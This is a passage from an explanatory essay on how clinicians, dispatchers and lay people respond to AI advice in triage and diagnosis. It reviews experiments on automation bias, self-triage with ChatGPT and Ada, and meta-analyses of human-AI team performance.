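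This contrast within one specialty shows why comparisons between specialties need caution. Doctors in the London sepsis simulation stopped most unsafe doses, but those doses were extreme, while a wrong BI-RADS category, the error in Dratsch's experiment, can look plausible. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show that intensive care doctors are more vigilant than radiologists.

### What a stored image allows

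A mammogram stays the same after a radiologist has read it, so a second radiologist can read the same image the next day without knowing what the first one decided. If a woman develops cancer a year later, reviewers can return to the image and judge whether the tumour was visible. They can also run a new version of the software on old images whose outcomes are known.

Triage leaves no comparable record. In the invented case of the 68-year-old woman with nausea, the nurse sees her colour and hears her speak, but the department stores only a few vital signs and a short note. An hour later she may look better or worse, so a colleague who examines her then doesn't see what the nurse saw. If she turns out to have had a heart attack, a reviewer can't see how she looked when she arrived. Reviewers can check whether the recommendation fitted the note, but the note may have left out the evidence that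 mattered.

The stored image also contains nearly everything the software used, so a radiologist who doubts a mark can look at that spot again and compare it with an earlier scan. In triage, the model combines the nurse's measurements with the patient's age and medical history, so she has no single place to look for the reason behind a recommended triage level.

An emergency department in Türkiye uses software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) tested how emergency physicians respond to such marks. In an online simulation, 231 physicians looked for collapsed lungs in 20 X-rays, first without the software's mark and then with it. Five of the X-rays showed a subtle collapse. In 339 readings of these five, the physicians initially said there was no collapse. After seeing the mark,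 they chose to order a CT scan in 211 of those 339 cases (62%).

In some of the other 128 readings, physicians may have relied too little on the software, which was right each time. But a physician convinced by the mark could also have decided to treat the patient without a scan. Cırıl and colleagues included no X-ray on which the software was wrong, so their study shows how marks can help physicians catch a diagnosis they had missed, but not how often physicians would act on a false mark. The Copenhagen alerts seem to have helped dispatchers catch a smaller share of missed cases, perhaps a quarter. The dispatchers had no marked spot to look at again, which may explain some of the difference, but they also received far more false alerts.

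Triage nurses have one advantage over radiologists, who can reread an image but can't get new evidence from it. A nurse can ask the patient another question or retake their blood pressure, and an illness that was invisible at first may be obvious an hour later.

Some evidence for the deskilling that AHRQ warns about comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that can become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a before-and-after study in which doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4% of patients before AI assistance became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop.

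### Delegating triage to an algorithm

In mass-casualty triage, there may be no agreed answer to judge errors against. A medic with four casualties and time to treat only one could choose the worst injured or the one most likely to survive. Experienced medics may disagree about which to choose even when they agree on every medical fact.

In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to study decisions of this kind, including triage on the battlefield and after disasters. The aim is to measure how a trusted person tends to make such decisions, build an algorithm that decides in a similar way, and test whether people are more willing to delegate to it. Under this approach, a medic might hand over a decision because the algorithm weighs lives, risks and resources as she would.

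Judging an algorithm by how closely it resembles the medic makes sense when the disagreement is about values, but it is a poor test of whether the algorithm will catch medical mistakes. If a medic tends to underestimate internal bleeding and the algorithm copies her judgement, it will too, and she will find its choices reassuring. An algorithm that shared her priorities but assessed the medical evidence independently would be more useful, though harder to build and perhaps harder to trust.

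Even strong evidence that medics would delegate triage to an algorithm would not show whether they would notice when it assigned a wrong priority. A person decides whether to delegate before seeing the algorithm's choice, and may not look at it afterwards.

The closest clinical evidence on scarce care is the Vienna experiment on intensive care beds, but its physicians kept the final decision and had far longer with each patient's record than a medic at a bombing has with a casualty. However, medics usually sort casualties again on the way to hospital, which gives them a chance to correct a first mistake.

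### Patients who triage themselves

A patient at home bears most of the harm from a wrong decision and has the least training to prevent it. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how advice affects such decisions. They gave one written case each to 600 people in Germany who were not medical professionals. The cases came from real patients who had described their symptoms while deciding whether to seek care.

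Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem at home. They then saw a results screen from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and chose again.

| | Ada, before | Ada, after | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice, all cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies recognised | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Self-care cases recognised | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

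Ada improved the decisions overall, but ChatGPT did not. Most of Ada's benefit came from people who had wanted to see a doctor about something they could treat at home. ChatGPT moved people towards more urgent care. People recognised emergencies more often with either tool, but each emergency figure appears to be based on only 22 people, and the increases could be due to chance.

Of the 65 participants who first chose correctly and then saw wrong advice, 43 (about two-thirds) kept their correct choice. The proportion was 21 of 29 (72%) with Ada and 22 of 36 (61%) with ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

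How often people accepted correct advice is harder to determine because the published figures conflict. They include 170 people in the Ada group who first chose wrongly and then received correct advice, but only about 141 people in that group can have chosen wrongly at first. The group's total number of correct answers rose by 34, even though at least eight people gave up a correct answer, so at least 42 must have switched from a wrong answer to a correct one. That is about 30% of those who were wrong at first.

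So most people, 73% in the Ada group and 83% in the ChatGPT group, kept their first choice whether or not it was right. They may have resisted wrong advice mainly because they were reluctant to change their minds. Clinicians in Mastrianni and colleagues' trauma experiment similarly often kept wrong answers when the AI's recommendation was right.

In interviews with another 24 people, Kopka and colleagues found that conflicting or overwhelming information often led people to choose more urgent care. One participant felt sure the case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. Escalating when in doubt protects the person who does it and mainly takes up other people's time. A triage nurse can't escalate every unclear case, because she is also responsible for the other patients in the waiting room.

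The trial left out much of the experience of judging one's own symptoms. Participants read about a stranger, spent about four minutes on the study and earned six extra cents for a correct final answer. A person with real chest pain can feel whether it is getting worse, but is also frightened and may want to hear that it is nothing. Either could change how they respond to on-screen advice to stay at home.

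### Better than the person, worse than the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone first looked for a general pattern across fields in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis that critics of mandatory clinician review cite. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, which puts different measures on one scale.

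People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but overall they did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. Several results show how this can look in practice. The first two come from their meta-analysis, the third from *Augmentation or erosion?*, the fourth from Spangler and colleagues' ambulance trial, and the last from Skitka's experiment.

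| Correct answers, or average score | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Choosing the sicker patient for an ambulance | 62.5% | 72.2% | 68.3% |
| Simulated flight tasks | 83.7% | 88% | 88.7% |

The Swedish dispatchers fit the general pattern closely. GPT-4 barely helped the physicians who used it, even though it scored far higher than they did. The most likely explanation is that they relied on it too little.

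The pattern isn't enough to decide whether a hospital should remove the clinician, partly because the experiments included only tasks that an AI could do alone, and triage usually isn't one of them. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The person and the AI did separate parts of the task in only three experiments.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a similar result for generative AI in the preprint *AutoAnalysis*, for which they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier review. People with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by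 hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors they did not find.

Explanations had no significant effect in the first synthesis but were associated with a larger benefit over people alone in the second. The second covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to chatbots than to risk models that estimate a patient's chance of admission. Its finding is also a correlation across experiments, and a larger benefit doesn't show that explanations helped people catch errors.

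### Setting or design

If clinical risk made people more careful with AI advice, clinicians should catch wrong advice more often than people doing harmless tasks. The available results don't show this:

| People and task | How often the advice was wrong | After wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Students, simulated flight | 6 recommendations in 100 events | 65% of wrong recommendations followed |
| Radiologists, mammograms | 12 of 40 images | 55 to 80% of ratings wrong |
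| Clinicians, cancer patients with COVID-19 | 2 of 10 patients | 57% of decisions wrong |
| Intensive care doctors, extreme drug doses | 2 of 6 patients | 17% of unsafe doses not stopped |
| Lay people, own triage choice already correct | One case each | 34% gave up the correct choice |

The clinical results alone range from 17% to 80%, a wider spread than any visible difference between clinicians and others. The lay people may look better than the radiologists only because Kopka's figure counts just those who started with the right answer, while the other rows include people who might have been wrong without any advice. By Kopka's measure, the typical participant in Johnson's experiment with invented creatures gave up a correct answer 58% of the time at low stakes, so results for lay people also vary greatly between experiments.

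Direct comparisons are rare. Adam and colleagues gave the same crisis-line cases to clinicians and non-experts and found that biased instructions swayed both about equally. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference either. The 2026 synthesis found that people recruited through online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants, possibly because they made less effort or knew less about the task. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of danger to a patient.

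Experiments at least partly support some of the differences in the first table. The students with perfect gauges showed that having evidence available is not enough if people don't look at it. A second person did not help in Skitka's experiment, but radiology's second readers usually work separately, which may make them better checkers than a partner at the same screen. The experienced radiologists' advantage fits the suggestion from the London simulation that clinicians catch errors by comparing the advice with a good answer of their own.

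None of these experiments compared participants who got immediate feedback with participants who got it late, so the effect of delayed feedback is an inference. It is reasonable to expect that a pilot who sees an error within minutes will learn faster when to distrust an aid than a triage nurse who never hears what happened to her patient. No study has shown that how readily people accept wrong advice depends on whether they share in the consequences of their mistakes, as pilots and patients do and nurses mostly don't.

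The bird-image and hotel-review tasks in the meta-analysis are a better way to test such ideas. Both used the same screen design and participant pool, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. People working with the AI were 17 points more accurate than the AI alone on birds, but 4 points less accurate on hotel reviews. Neither task carried any danger, so danger can't explain the difference, which most likely came from how much the participants knew about birds.
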